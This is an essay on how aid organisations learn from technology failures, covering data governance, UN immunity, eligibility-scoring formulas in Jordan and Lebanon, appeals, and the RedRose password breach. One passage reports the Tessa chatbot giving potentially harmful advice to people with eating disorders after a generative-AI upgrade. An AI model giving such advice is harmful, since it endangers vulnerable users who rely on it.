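# What humanitarian technology failures show about learning from AI incidents

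## How aid organisations use technology and who answers for its failures

Humanitarian aid is the food, cash, shelter and medical care that outside organisations bring to people affected by war, disaster or displacement. To deliver it, these organisations need to record who lives in which camp, how many children each household has, and who has already collected this month's ration. Over the past two decades they have moved many of these records from paper into registration databases, added fingerprint and iris checks, and replaced some food deliveries with electronic cash. AI tools are the most recent addition. When one of these systems fails, a family may lose its ration, or an armed group may learn where the family lives.

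Two conditions make it hard for aid organisations to learn from technology failures. The people they serve (affected people, also called beneficiaries or aid recipients) can rarely refuse a system, complain about it effectively or sue its owner. And an organisation that admits a mistake may lose its funding. Anyone designing a reporting system for AI failures faces versions of both problems, so the aid record is worth studying. However, most of that record concerns stolen data and failures of consent or registration, and very little of it concerns AI, so lessons for AI have to be drawn by analogy.

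### From donor to recipient

The money usually comes from a donor, meaning a government, a foundation or a private giver. The donor pays a UN agency or a large charity, which designs the programme and chooses the system that will hold the records. The agency or charity often pays a second organisation, an implementing partner, to register families and hand out the aid. Either organisation may rent its software from a technology vendor. Affected people, whose names and faces are in the database, have almost no say in these decisions.

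The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, had 977 partner charities across 65 country offices in 2021, according to an internal audit of how those partners handled data (WFP, 2023). It paid them USD 668 million that year and reached 105 million people. The 16 partners the auditors examined closely used a mixture of WFP's own platform, local databases, spreadsheets and paper. Many had no privacy or information-security policy, and few had put anyone in charge of data protection. Within WFP, the duty to check on partners was spread across country offices, regional bureaux and headquarters "without clear designation", so there could easily be nobody responsible for finding a partner's weaknesses.

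Control over the data is much more centralised. Under WFP's *Field Level Agreements Data Protection Conditions Frequently Asked Questions*, an undated guide for partners, WFP is the "data controller", the party that decides what to collect and why, and it accepts accountability for wrongs done to beneficiaries. The partner is a "processor" and works on WFP's instructions. A partner that discovers a breach must tell WFP within 24 hours, and may not tell beneficiaries, regulators or the press until it has agreed the message with WFP. If a beneficiary asks a partner to correct her record, the partner must pass the request to WFP within five business days and take no action itself. There is a case for central control, since a careless announcement in a war zone can also do damage, but it leaves the staff who meet affected people with the least freedom to tell them that something has gone wrong.

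The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, is a little less strict. Its model contract for partners, the *Data Protection Agreement*, gives the partner 48 hours to report an actual or suspected breach, and the two sides then consult on how to tell people. When the partner handles data on UNHCR's behalf, it remains liable for its subcontractors' mistakes.

Vendors complicate this further because they can change a product after the customer has chosen it. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a study for the digital-rights group Access Now based on 70 interviews, found that AI mostly enters aid organisations through updates and add-ons to software they already have. Coppi gives the example of Karim, a chatbot that a start-up first built for displaced young people in Lebanon. The company later renamed it Tessa and supplied it to a US charity for people with eating disorders.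 At that point Tessa could only give answers that researchers had written in advance. The company then added generative AI in a system upgrade, and the bot began giving users potentially harmful advice. The company maintains that the contract allowed the upgrade, but the charity says that nobody told it and that it would have refused. The charity took the bot down, but the dispute over responsibility remained unresolved.

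Donors also influence how aid organisations use technology. According to Coppi, support for biometric checks has faded in much of the sector but persists where donors or security policies demand them. A donor can therefore decide what data refugees must give to receive food, without ever holding that data or meeting the refugees.

### Why consent is weak

UN data policies define consent in the usual way, as agreement that a person gives freely, specifically and with the relevant information. A mother at a registration desk who needs flour today cannot consent freely, however clear the form is. Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, add that she also lacks the relevant information, because nobody at the desk can foresee which datasets an agency will later link or which company will process them. Nhando (2026), a human rights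 lawyer, extends the point to AI in the opinion piece *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis*, arguing that people who gave their details to get food never agreed to have an AI tool process them.

The agencies partly concede this, since their rules let them use personal data without consent. UNHCR's *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* (2022) lists six permitted grounds for using personal data, including consent and the needs of UNHCR's mandate. WFP likewise chooses the ground itself, and tells partners when to ask for consent and what wording to use. Relying on the mandate is arguably more honest than collecting signatures that nobody could withhold, but it also removes the one moment at which a person might have said no. People still have a right to object afterwards, though UNHCR may reject an objection for "overriding operational needs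 and priorities".

Better-worded forms would not fix this, because the problem is the bargain itself. Vinck and Pham therefore focus on what happens later. They argue that no organisation should let an AI system's output determine access to aid unless the people concerned have a meaningful appeal and a human official has clear authority to reverse the result.

### Immunity, and the rules that stand in for law

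A person can go to a regulator or a court if a company mishandles her data, but she generally cannot if a UN agency does. The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946) gives the organisation immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives that immunity. The convention also makes the UN's property and archives inviolable wherever they are and whoever holds them. Section 29 requires the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private-law disputes, but leaves the UN to design them.

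The UN holds that only its internal rules may govern how it handles data, and that the EU may not impose its own law on the UN, either directly or through the vendors and partners that deal with it. Miguel de Serpa Soares, then the UN's chief lawyer, set out this position in *Impact of European Union Data Protection Law* (2024), a letter to the board that coordinates Europe's data regulators. According to JD Supra's *How does GDPR apply to the transfer of personal data*, the board answered that organisations subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) must still comply with it when they exchange data with international bodies.

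Lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR applies to such bodies. The European Commission thinks it does not, even when they are inside the EU, and ICRC (2022) quoted this view with approval. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which is not part of the UN but claims similar protection.) Kuner (2020), in *The GDPR and International Organizations*, finds the Commission's reasoning weak. He points out that immunity in diplomatic law is a procedural bar, which stops a court from enforcing a duty but does not show that the duty never existed. Kuner's own account makes clear that this distinction changes little for an injured refugee, because no regulator or court can act on the duty. He does identify a softer kind of enforcement, since funders can make GDPR standards a condition of their grants and vendors can write them into their contracts. The UN's letter was trying to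 stop this kind of pressure.

Immunity helps agencies protect refugees' data. A persecuting government would want to seize a refugee database, and inviolability gives an agency, and a partner holding its data, a legal ground for refusing. UNHCR's model contract bars partners from passing its data to the authorities of the country refugees fled, except under an agreed return programme and with the refugees' consent. But the same immunity also blocks claims by refugees.

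Internal policy fills the gap but offers less protection than law. The common base is the UN System Chief Executives Board's 2018 *Principles on Personal Data Protection and Privacy*. Géry and Norodom (2023), in *The Legal Protection of International Organisations' Data*, judge UN rules "relatively vague" and not equivalent to the European standard. Under UNHCR's policy, one of the fuller ones, a refugee complains first to the official responsible for the data. If she gets no answer or an unsatisfactory one, she may ask for redress. A review committee with at least one outside member makes a recommendation, and the High Commissioner, who heads UNHCR, decides. The only possible remedies are information, a copy, a correction, a deletion, a halt to the processing or a written apology. UNHCR rules out financial compensation, and nobody can require it to make a public statement.

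The same policy has a rule on automated decisions, with gaps that matter for AI. UNHCR promises not to subject people to automated decisions with significant adverse effects, but it allows three exceptions, including decisions authorised by its own administrative rules. A decision also counts as automated only if no individual reviews or intervenes in it, so the rule may not cover a score that an official approves with one click. The data policy that the United Nations (2024) issued for its Secretariat, which includes the UN's aid-coordination office, goes further in one respect. It calls for a written risk assessment for any use of AI to process personal data.

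Unlike UN agencies, charities are private bodies subject to the data-protection and liability laws of the countries where they are registered or work. When they act for a UN agency, though, the agency's immunity covers the data they hold for it. One charity can therefore keep two sets of records in the same office, only one of which a regulator oversees. Under the GDPR, a data processor reports a breach to the controller, which reports it to the regulator. But if the controller is the World Food Programme, it does not have to report the breach to anyone outside the UN.

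### Where AI is in use

Aid workers today use AI mostly for office work such as drafting proposals, translating and summarising, usually with commercial tools such as ChatGPT. In an often-cited survey, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025), 93% of respondents had used AI and 22% had a formal AI policy at work. The academy, a training body, ran the survey with the non-profit Data Friendly Space, which owns an AI platform for aid work, and collected 2,539 responses from 144 countries and territories. The percentages count people, not organisations, a difference that gets lost when others cite the figures. The two organisations distributed the survey largely through their own networks, so respondents were probably keener on technology than their colleagues.

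A follow-up survey in January 2026, reported in the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), drew 1,729 responses. Of the respondents, 95.3% had used AI for work and 23.3% reported a formal policy. Both figures had changed too little since the earlier survey to mean much in a self-selected sample. The differences between types of organisation were larger. A policy existed for 39% of respondents at UN agencies, 31% at international charities and 13% at local organisations, although local staff were the heaviest daily users. About 30% of all respondents now used AI agents, software that takes actions on a user's behalf.

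The systems that deal directly with affected people are fewer and more varied. The International Rescue Committee, a large charity, runs Signpost AI, whose chatbots use staff-vetted articles to answer low-risk questions in several languages. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, is piloting a flood forecast that triggers payments before the flood arrives.

Writing case notes is a less visible use of these tools and perhaps a riskier one. Nhando describes a child-protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria who entered names and risk details into ChatGPT to draft a court report. The draft played down the danger to the child, and investigators thought the worker might have used ChatGPT in up to 100 cases. The employer was a government department, but aid caseworkers write similar notes and have access to the same tools.

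Eligibility scoring carries the highest stakes. An agency scores each household on recorded traits such as family size or disability, using either a formula or a model with weights learned from survey data, and households that miss the cut-off get nothing. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve write in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, a briefing for a proposed assurance standard called SAFE AI, that AI already "determines who receives aid, who is flagged, who is excluded". Coppi found that most systems were still in pilots and that AI was marginal to the sector's technology. His account is probably closer to most aid work, but a single scoring system in a large programme can decide the rations of many households.

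### Incidents and the steps of learning from them

An incident is an event in which a technology harmed people or exposed them to harm. A near miss is a failure or weakness found before anyone is known to have been harmed by it. An AI incident is an incident in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system played a part.

That last wording follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. Its 2024 definition covers events in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD classes events that could plausibly lead to such harms separately, as "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts alleged harms and near harms as incidents. If a tester finds before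 launch that a scoring model drops widows from the list, that is a near miss, which the OECD would call a hazard and the database could list as an incident. The theft of an ordinary registration database is an incident, but not an AI incident under either test.

Incident learning is the whole process that should follow a failure. Somebody notices the harm, and somebody with authority acts on the warning. Investigators establish what happened. The organisation notifies the people at risk and tells funders, authorities or the public. It repairs the harm and fixes the system, and someone checks that this was done. It then shares what it learned with others who may use the same software. The order can vary, because people in danger need to be told long before an investigation ends.

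### How far the comparison with AI reaches

Humanitarian technology failures most resemble other AI incidents when the problem comes from the position people are in rather than from the technology. A benefit claimant screened by an algorithm depends on the decision much as a refugee does. An employer or hospital that buys an AI system may know as little about the vendor's latest update as the charity that bought Tessa. Legal recourse is often weak in both settings, though for different reasons. Refugees are blocked by legal immunity, while a benefit claimant may be able to go to court but never learn that an algorithm was involved. Aid is the extreme case, and it shows how organisations behave when almost no one outside them can make them answer for failures.

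The parallel with AI incidents is weaker when it comes to noticing failures, because the theft of a database is a discrete event. After the 2026 attack on WFP's registration system for Palestinians, Access Now could count the 17 days that passed before WFP told people. The stolen file also identifies the people who need to be told.

A biased score may leave no such trace. In their own tests, Vinck and Pham found that language models handled plainly stated needs such as hunger reasonably well, but did worse where fear or stigma shaped what people said. If an agency used such a model to summarise thousands of interviews, the summary could leave out women who only hinted at violence. Nothing would alert the agency, and the women would have no wrong decision to complain about. To find the problem, someone would have to reread a sample of the interviews or compare results across groups. They would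 also need to know the exposure, which is the number of people or decisions in which the harm could have occurred. Even then, those owed an explanation might include people whom the system left out and for whom the agency holds no record.

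## Noticing harm when the people harmed cannot easily complain

A wrongly refused ration can stay out of every public record for reasons unrelated to how much harm it did. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database of AI incidents. The paper is about AI in general, but the filters fit aid closely. Suppose a scoring model refuses cash to a widow who should have received it.

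The harm has to be visible to somebody to pass the detection filter. The widow knows that she got no money, but she cannot tell whether the refusal was wrong, because wrong and correct refusals arrive as the same text message. Many Kenyans wrongly listed as refugees found out only years later, when they applied for identity cards. Somebody then has to recognise the refusal as a failure of the AI system (attribution), but the widow may blame bad luck or a corrupt official. Somebody has to make a record that survives (recording), and the record has to reach a person who reports it (disclosure). The database has to pick up that report (capture), and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

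The AI Incident Database gets most of its submissions from a small number of people. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit incidents they have read about in articles, so a harm that no journalist covers is unlikely to be recorded.

Mengesha and colleagues name six biases that act on the filters: visibility, detection, disclosure incentive, media salience, geography and language, and victim voice. Disclosure incentive and victim voice correspond to the two conditions that make it hard for aid organisations to learn from failures. The effects of the biases multiply as a case moves through the filters. The researchers describe a harm that would probably never reach a database, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to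 pursue a claim, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. Aid eligibility scoring shares nearly all of these features.

To illustrate the losses, suppose a model scores 100,000 households and refuses 20,000 of them, 4,000 wrongly. The pass rates below are invented, since nobody has measured them for aid. The last two columns show a second group with the same 4,000 wrongful refusals but half the chance of passing each of the first four filters, perhaps because its members speak a minority language and distrust the office that registered them.

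| Filter | Pass rate | Cases left of 4,000 | Pass rate, second group | Cases left of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 2,000 | 25% | 1,000 |
| Attribution | 20% | 400 | 10% | 100 |
| Recording | 50% | 200 | 25% | 25 |
| Disclosure | 10% | 20 | 5% | 1.25 |
| Capture | 50% | 10 | 50% | 0.6 |
| Scope | 100% | 10 | 100% | 0.6 |

Ten cases reach the database from the first group and, on average, fewer than one from the second, because halving all four rates divides the result by 16. Anyone who compared the two counts would conclude that the model had treated the second group far better, although it made as many mistakes there. Improving one filter doesn't help much. If a better complaint desk doubled the disclosure rate for the first group, the database would hold 20 cases from that group, or half a percent of its wrongful refusals.

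### Checking refusals at random

The agency in this example has something that no database editor has, which is a list of all 20,000 refusals. It can draw 200 of them at random and send staff to find out how each household actually lives. Since a fifth of the refusals are wrong, the staff should find about 40 errors. From 40 in 200 the agency would estimate an error rate of 20%, with a 95% margin of about 5.5 percentage points:

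$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{200}}$$

Applied to 20,000 refusals, that gives roughly 2,900 to 5,100 wrongly refused households. The range is wide, but ten database entries would give no estimate. The check also works even if nobody complains.

Checking a sample of refusals by home visit depends on staff being able to establish the truth there, which is harder for some decisions than for others. It also misses families who never reached the registration desk, and finding them would take a survey of the whole area. 200 visits are also too few to learn much about a small group. If one refusal in twenty concerns a widow, the sample will contain about ten widows, so an agency worried about widows should draw a separate sample of them.

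For harms too diffuse or private for individual reports, Mengesha and colleagues likewise recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. An organisation that screens people with AI usually has a list of the people it screened, because the system stores its decisions. It may be reluctant to use that list, because once staff have found 40 wrongly refused families, the organisation owes those families their money and knows that there are probably thousands more.

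### Takaful, Jordan's cash programme

Jordan's government launched the cash programme Takaful in 2019 with World Bank financing. It is a state welfare scheme for Jordanian citizens, not humanitarian aid in the strict sense, but it selects households much as aid agencies do. *Automated Neglect* (2023), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, is the most detailed account of Takaful's failures. It draws on 70 interviews, 36 of them with individuals or families who had applied to the programme, and on posts in two Facebook groups where applicants exchanged information.

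The National Aid Fund, the government agency that runs the programme, first screens out households that fail basic conditions, such as having a Jordanian head and living below the official poverty line. It then estimates the income and wealth of the rest from 57 indicators, ranks them, and pays the poorest until the places run out. Much of the data comes from a registry linked to 37 government bodies. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so at least 280,000 would have missed out under any ranking. This makes it very hard for a refused family to tell whether the formula ranked it wrongly or there were too few places.

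The fund declined to publish the full list of indicators or their weights, saying they were for internal use and constantly changing, but it did describe some of the indicators. The fund automatically rejects any household that has a car under five years old, or whose business is worth at least 3,000 dinars (about $4,200). Owning an older car lowers the chance of selection, and using more water or electricity can too. Human Rights Watch objected that poor families often use more electricity because they live in badly insulated flats with old appliances. In one of Jordan's poorest villages, people told the researchers that they kept old cars to fetch water and sometimes could not afford the fuel. Several suspected that owning a car had kept them from getting the benefit, but without the weights neither they nor Human Rights Watch could confirm it.

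A clearer error concerns household size. The formula ranks larger families as needier but counts only Jordanian members, and Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship to a foreign husband or his children. The fund confirmed that it treats most such families as a household of one. A woman the report calls Fatima had an Egyptian husband and four children. After one round of emergency payments that did cover families like hers, she applied three more times, and the fund refused her each time. She appealed online, and the fund upheld its decision without telling her why. She suspected that her marriage was the reason but had no way to find out.

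The application form could also remove the evidence that something was wrong. Applicants, shop staff who helped people apply and one of the fund's own employees said that the website rejected any form on which a family's expenses were higher than its income. The fund disputed this, saying that it allowed a gap of about 20% and had introduced the cap after an audit found people declaring no income alongside high expenses. Ten applicants admitted changing their figures to get past the error message. The fund's files then showed families who could live on what they earned, so an auditor working only from the files would have found nothing odd.

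The World Bank replied that Takaful was "amongst the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty reduction programs" in Jordan, and that technology could not replace contact between institutions and people. It was working with the fund to refine the formula and expected to publish an evaluation in July 2023. The fund pointed out that about a quarter of the recipients owned cars and that, apart from the two disqualifying rules, no single indicator excluded anyone. These replies are compatible with most of what Human Rights Watch found, since a programme can reach many poor people and still refuse others for bad reasons. The interviews show how the formula can go wrong, but they were not a random sample, so it remains unclear how often this happened.

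Nobody outside the fund could establish whether the formula was AI, either. Two specialists from an AI research institute read the government's technical description and could not tell whether developers had set the weights by hand or a model had learned them. The AI Incident Database still includes the Human Rights Watch report, so Takaful did get through all six filters, because a well-funded international organisation spent a year and a half on interviews. The fund had received about 100,000 appeals in the first ten months of 2022 alone.

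In 2024, Jordan's government approved a plan to extend the registry to five more services for the poor, including health insurance and help for people with disabilities, according to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024). A family whose record is wrong could now lose several kinds of support at once.

### Cash for refugees in Lebanon

In Lebanon, researchers did measure how often an aid formula was wrong. Since 2016, UNHCR and WFP have used this formula to decide which Syrian refugee families receive monthly cash and food money. *Targeting Humanitarian Aid Using Administrative Data* (Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues, 2019) explains how the 2018 version worked; three of the paper's seven authors were UNHCR staff. The agencies had asked 4,667 households how much they spent. The researchers matched the answers to UNHCR's registration records and fitted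 a regression that predicts a family's spending from facts such as its size, its members' ages and schooling, disability and district. The method, LASSO, is a simple form of machine learning that drops predictors which add little. The researchers could then score every registered family. A family counted as "severely vulnerable" if its predicted spending was below $87 per person per month.

The exclusion error was 25.5%, meaning that of the households that spent less than $87, the formula placed about one in four above the line. Of the households it placed below the line, 32.2% spent more than $87. Choosing families at random would have produced errors of about 50% on both measures, so the formula was much better than chance but still missed many poor families. The 25.5% is a share of all poor households, so it is not comparable to the 20% in the invented example, which was a share of refusals.

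The agencies then ran a check close to the random one described above. In July 2018 survey staff, working in pairs and without knowing the scores, visited 521 randomly chosen households that had not been in the original survey. The exclusion error was 18%. This did not reflect an improvement in the formula, since the visits covered 11 of Lebanon's 26 districts, and the original survey data had given 20% for those same districts. The check mainly confirmed that the first estimate was sound, and it took a few hundred home visits in a programme that allocated more than $300 million a year.

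The visits also revealed a weakness in judging need by spending. Staff rated the desperate steps each family was taking to get by, and families taking more severe steps tended to have slightly higher predicted spending. The correlation was weak (0.133), but a good measure of need would have predicted lower spending for these families. Altındağ and colleagues concluded that agencies should give such families another way into the programme.

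UNHCR already had an appeals process, and its *Outcome Monitoring Report* on the 2018–2019 round explains the rules. Families learned by text message whether they would receive cash, and could then file a grievance with a call centre or at a reception centre. In September and October 2018 the agency collected 67,500 grievances. It admitted 2,740 families, about one for every 25 grievances, to places it had reserved for appeals.

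For an appeal to succeed, a family had to be receiving no other cash or food aid (or have just lost it), match one of several profiles that the programme typically left out, and be severely vulnerable according to the formula. Because of the last condition, an appeal could help a family that the formula had rated as poor but the budget had not reached, but a family wrongly rated as less vulnerable would be rejected again for the same reason. Appeals of this kind are worth having, but they don't correct errors in the model, so a developer could not use the number of successful appeals to measure how often the model was wrong.

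The families who got in showed which kinds of households the formula had missed. They averaged 4.7 members, compared with 8.3 among families the formula had selected directly, and 10% were headed by an elderly person, compared with 1% of the others. UNHCR evidently knew that small and elderly households tended to be left out, because it had written the profiles to include them.

UNHCR and WFP had no appeals process for the aid cycle from June to August 2026. WFP's *2026 Targeting Cycle* (2026), a help page for refugees, explains that the cycle was short, that far more families were vulnerable than the budget could cover, and that the agencies preferred to spend everything on the first selection instead of holding places back. This is partly reasonable, because an appeal that cannot lead to payment wastes a family's time. But agencies also learn from appeals whom they have missed, and UNHCR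 and WFP gave up that information when money was shortest. They could have recorded objections without promising anyone a place.

The agencies have found more ordinary mistakes by checking. WFP suspended aid to 42,000 households in Lebanon from June 2025 until it could verify them. By mid-September it had reinstated about 20,000, so nearly half were found to qualify after up to three months without aid. If WFP had waited for complaints instead of verifying every case, it would probably have reinstated far fewer.

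### Who complains, and who gets an answer

Surveys from both countries suggest that a complaint channel can work well for the people who reach it but still miss most people with complaints. In a 2020 survey by the National Aid Fund and UNICEF, which Human Rights Watch cites, 75% of Takaful applicants did not know they had a right to give feedback or complain about registration, and 67% had never heard of the helpline.

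For a later evaluation published by the National Aid Fund (2022), an outside consultancy surveyed 485 people who were already receiving money from the fund. Among those who had never used the fund's call centre, 78% did not know it existed. Of those who had tried it, 19% never reached an operator. Among callers who did get through, 97% said they got the help they wanted. However, three-quarters of the callers had asked about eligibility, and only 5% of respondents had called to complain. The survey did not include families the fund had refused, who had the most reason to complain.

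The evaluators also found that the complaint software recorded when staff opened and closed a case but not how they resolved it. A closed case could mean that a clerk had corrected an error or had sent a text message confirming the refusal. Staff had little time for anything more. According to WFP, which helped to set up the call centre, 13 operators handled almost 30,000 calls a month, or about 2,300 each. The official figures therefore don't show how often staff corrected errors. The fund told Human Rights Watch that it had a 98% response rate, and Zawya's *13.5% of population supported by monthly cash transfers*, a news report on the fund's work in 2025, repeats its statement that it had fully addressed all complaints.

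In Lebanon, UNHCR interviewed 385 of the families who had won their appeals in the 2018 round. Almost 70% knew how to report a problem with their bank card or PIN, compared with more than 90% in the agency's usual surveys of cash recipients. The figure was lower even though these families had already used a complaint channel successfully. Only 4% had reported a problem or asked a question since joining the programme. Almost all of them said the agency had resolved the matter, but they were only about 15 families.

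Some people stay silent for practical reasons. Calls to the Jordanian centre were not free, and about a fifth of Jordan's population had no mobile phone. One man whose payments had stopped went to his local ministry office, which sent him to another office ninety minutes away. He found dozens of people ahead of him in the queue and went home. Others saw no point in trying. Fatima, who decided to stop applying, told Human Rights Watch, "There's nothing I can do." Fear may also play a part, although the evidence here is indirect. An applicant who had altered her income to satisfy the website would have to admit it to explain what had gone wrong.

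Many people also do not know that there is a formula to complain about. Recipients in Lebanon did not clearly understand how agencies chose households, according to the *Community Based Targeting Report* by the CALP Network, a group of organisations working on cash aid. *The hidden costs of opaque targeting* (de Soye and Saghir, 2026) argues that this opacity feeds misinformation and resentment between Lebanese and Syrian communities. In Jordan, fourteen people told Human Rights Watch that they distrusted the selection, and nine of them blamed nepotism or corruption, which the researchers could not verify. Any complaints from those nine would be about dishonest officials. Whoever sorted the complaints would have no reason to file them as evidence of a fault in a model, which is how cases fail the attribution filter.

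When people do know about a decision and how to contest it, they contest it in large numbers. *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* (Baliki, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that WFP ran when it had to cut food aid to Lebanese citizens in 2024. The experiment divided 58,501 households at random into four groups and used a different method in each to choose the 43% who would keep their aid. Three methods were predictive formulas, and the fourth was a simple score based on how many signs of vulnerability a household showed.

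Of the dropped households that none of the four methods would have kept, half appealed, compared with 62% of those that the three other methods would have kept. An appeal was therefore only a weak sign that a household had been wrongly dropped. An agency that treated every appeal as an error would have greatly overestimated its mistakes, and one that looked only at appeals would have missed 38% of the households with the strongest case for being kept, because they never appealed. Appeals were more useful for comparing methods. The simple score drew substantially more appeals than the formulas did, and it also dropped more households with few assets.

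The same trial makes it harder to define an error. For 61% of the households, keeping their food aid depended on the method, yet average food security and well-being hardly differed between the four groups. Before an agency can count wrongful refusals, it has to decide what it means by need. Losing the aid clearly harmed households, whichever method was responsible. Six months later, the dropped households ate less well and relied more on harmful ways of coping. Their trust in aid agencies had also fallen sharply and was still low after a year, which probably makes them less likely to report the next problem.

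### Complaint channels outside the agency

In both Jordan and Lebanon, the organisation that refused a family also judged its appeal. It wrote the rules for appeals, decided how to count them and, in Lebanon in 2026, decided not to allow any. When the organisation is a UN agency, its immunity usually prevents the family from going to a court or regulator instead. If a separate body with its own staff and budget heard appeals, it would not be defending its own refusals, and people who fear losing their aid might speak to it more freely.

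The idea is old, and its results have been modest. After severe criticism of the relief effort that followed the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, a group of British aid agencies set up a Humanitarian Ombudsman Project, but it never produced a permanent ombudsman. The agencies moved towards shared standards, and in 2003 they founded the Humanitarian Accountability Partnership, which certified organisations that chose to join. In 2015 the partnership merged into another membership body, the CHS Alliance. Standards can require a charity to have a complaint channel, but a family that the charity has refused must normally still complain to the charity first.

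Outside monitoring has lasted better than outside power to decide cases. CAMEALEON, the network of charities behind *Transparency and Accountability from the Bottom up* (2025), monitors cash aid in Lebanon independently of the UN agencies. It can publish what it finds but cannot overturn a refusal of aid, and in 2025 it was still asking for responsive call centres and clear information about eligibility. Human Rights Watch was in a similar position in Jordan, where it could describe Fatima's case but could not see her score.

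Giving outsiders more power has real drawbacks. If they have access to refugees' files, the files can leak from one more place. A new hotline costs money that could buy food, and it might confuse people further, since callers in Jordan already complained that operators passed them between departments. An independent hotline that could only forward messages to the agency would hardly justify these drawbacks.

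An outside body would be more useful if it did not have to wait for people to call. The agency could give it a list of refused households with the names removed, and the body could choose 200 at random and visit them with agency staff. It would then see personal details for 200 families instead of 20,000. It would also need the authority to have wrong scores changed. In Lebanon, appellants could not get a wrong score changed even when the appeals process was running. The same arrangement would suit a welfare office or an employer that screens people with AI, as long as someone outside the organisation draws the sample.

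## Acting on warnings from staff, auditors and outside researchers

Somebody with authority still has to act when a random check of 200 refused households finds 40 errors, or when a clerk mentions that everyone in the office shares one password. Such warnings often concern near misses, the failures that take the least money and effort to learn from. The organisation can repair the weakness before it has to compensate anyone, trace stolen data or work out which families are in danger.

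A near miss is also easy to ignore, because nothing has happened yet. Repairs cost money now, delay usually has no consequences for a while, and the people who would suffer from it don't make the decision. In aid, it is also often unclear who is responsible for fixing the weakness. Stephen McDonald of the Centre for Humanitarian Leadership told Cornish (2017), in *New security concerns raised for RedRose digital payment systems*, that programme staff often choose a vendor without consulting security specialists, and that infrastructure staff often take no interest in a system that doesn't run on their own network. Many charities also have no money for the work. A specialist quoted in Devex's *Why your NGO needs in-house data security expertise* described organisations that spend their limited resources on their missions and lack the staff and systems to protect data.

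When the warning comes from outside, managers may also wonder why the messenger was looking.

### RedRose and Mautinoa

RedRose, a young company based in Turkey and the UK, supplied an online platform that aid organisations used to keep recipients' records and manage vouchers and cash. Catholic Relief Services (CRS), a US charity with an annual income of about $900 million, was one customer. In November 2017 Mautinoa Technologies, a start-up preparing to bid for a payments contract with the Norwegian Refugee Council, studied RedRose's product as "competitive research". It found a default user name and password in RedRose's public training material and tried them on a live CRS project in West Africa. CRS had never changed them, so Mautinoa was able to log in to an administrator's account.

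Mautinoa could see the names, photographs, family details, PINs and map coordinates of more than 8,000 families, according to The Citizen's *Security lapses leave beneficiary data at risk*, a reprint of a report by the aid news agency IRIN. It could also edit the records, which covered about $4 million from donors including the US government and the European Commission. Emerson Tan, Mautinoa's chief executive, told Cornish that his most junior employee had needed 45 minutes to get in. The company downloaded tens of thousands of individual records and probed other customers' systems without getting in. Tan said he and his employee then panicked and stopped. They later deleted the data at CRS's request.

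Mautinoa sent its findings to CRS, the ICRC, the charity Mercy Corps and a network of organisations working on electronic cash, but not to RedRose. Tan said he wanted to "avoid a cover up" and pointed to a corruption scandal at an organisation where RedRose's chief executive had previously worked. CRS read the report on 20 November, and Tan took the story to the press that week.

RedRose replied through a lawyer, calling the access "unlawful, unethical, reckless" and industrial espionage. It described the event as an isolated failure of password management that posed no risk to clients or beneficiaries. It said its defences had worked, since Mautinoa had failed to enter any other client's system. It also said it had deactivated the password and would commission a full security test.

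At least ten other aid groups used the platform, and they reacted differently to the same news. Oxfam stopped uploading new data and asked RedRose for a full report. It went ahead with staff training in Bangladesh but didn't use real data. The charity CARE had used a RedRose server in West Africa until that May, and that server went offline. The ICRC, which was testing the product in three countries, continued its pilot and said it would stop if a serious threat emerged. DanChurchAid, a Danish charity, concluded that Mautinoa had broken the law and misunderstood parts of the system. It also found "some issues around weak passwords" in its own use of the platform and told its administrators in Ethiopia and Lebanon to tighten access.

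In CRS's first public statement, a spokesman said there was no risk to distributions or payments, but a stranger had just copied the photographs and locations of poor families. Eight months later, in an interview for *'Be prepared:' What one NGO learned from a data security breach* (Abrahams, 2018), CRS's chief information officer, Karl Lowe, said the fault "was squarely on our shoulders". He had spent Thanksgiving removing the compromised account and resetting passwords, and his team then did the same on all of the roughly 30 RedRose systems CRS ran. CRS later hired security staff, wrote a plan for future breaches and set up a data protection group with members from every department. It also began privacy impact assessments to establish, before a system starts, what data it really needs and what could go wrong.

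Lowe considered communication the key to the response. CRS told its donors, the Catholic Church and its partners on the ground, and updated them as it learned more. Neither Lowe nor the spokesman in 2017 mentioned telling the families. A local partner may have told them, but there is no public record of this. Lowe said that when CRS set up the system, it had no process for explaining to people what it would do with their data, so many of the families may not have known that the records existed.

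RedRose's complaint that a competitor, Mautinoa, had found the problem deserves some weight. Mautinoa stood to gain if aid organisations lost confidence in RedRose just before a tender, so there is good reason to doubt claims that only Mautinoa could vouch for. It said the platform had deeper flaws, which both RedRose and CRS denied. Seth Hardy, an outside security researcher, read Mautinoa's report for Cornish and thought the problem was systemic, but he had not tested the platform himself. An independent test with published results could have settled the dispute.

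But the password worked whatever the motive, and CRS could confirm this within minutes. The families were equally exposed whoever found it. Rivals are also among the few people with both the skill and the incentive to examine such a product closely. CRS had asked for proof of security when it bought the system, but this had not revealed that a live project was still using the default password.

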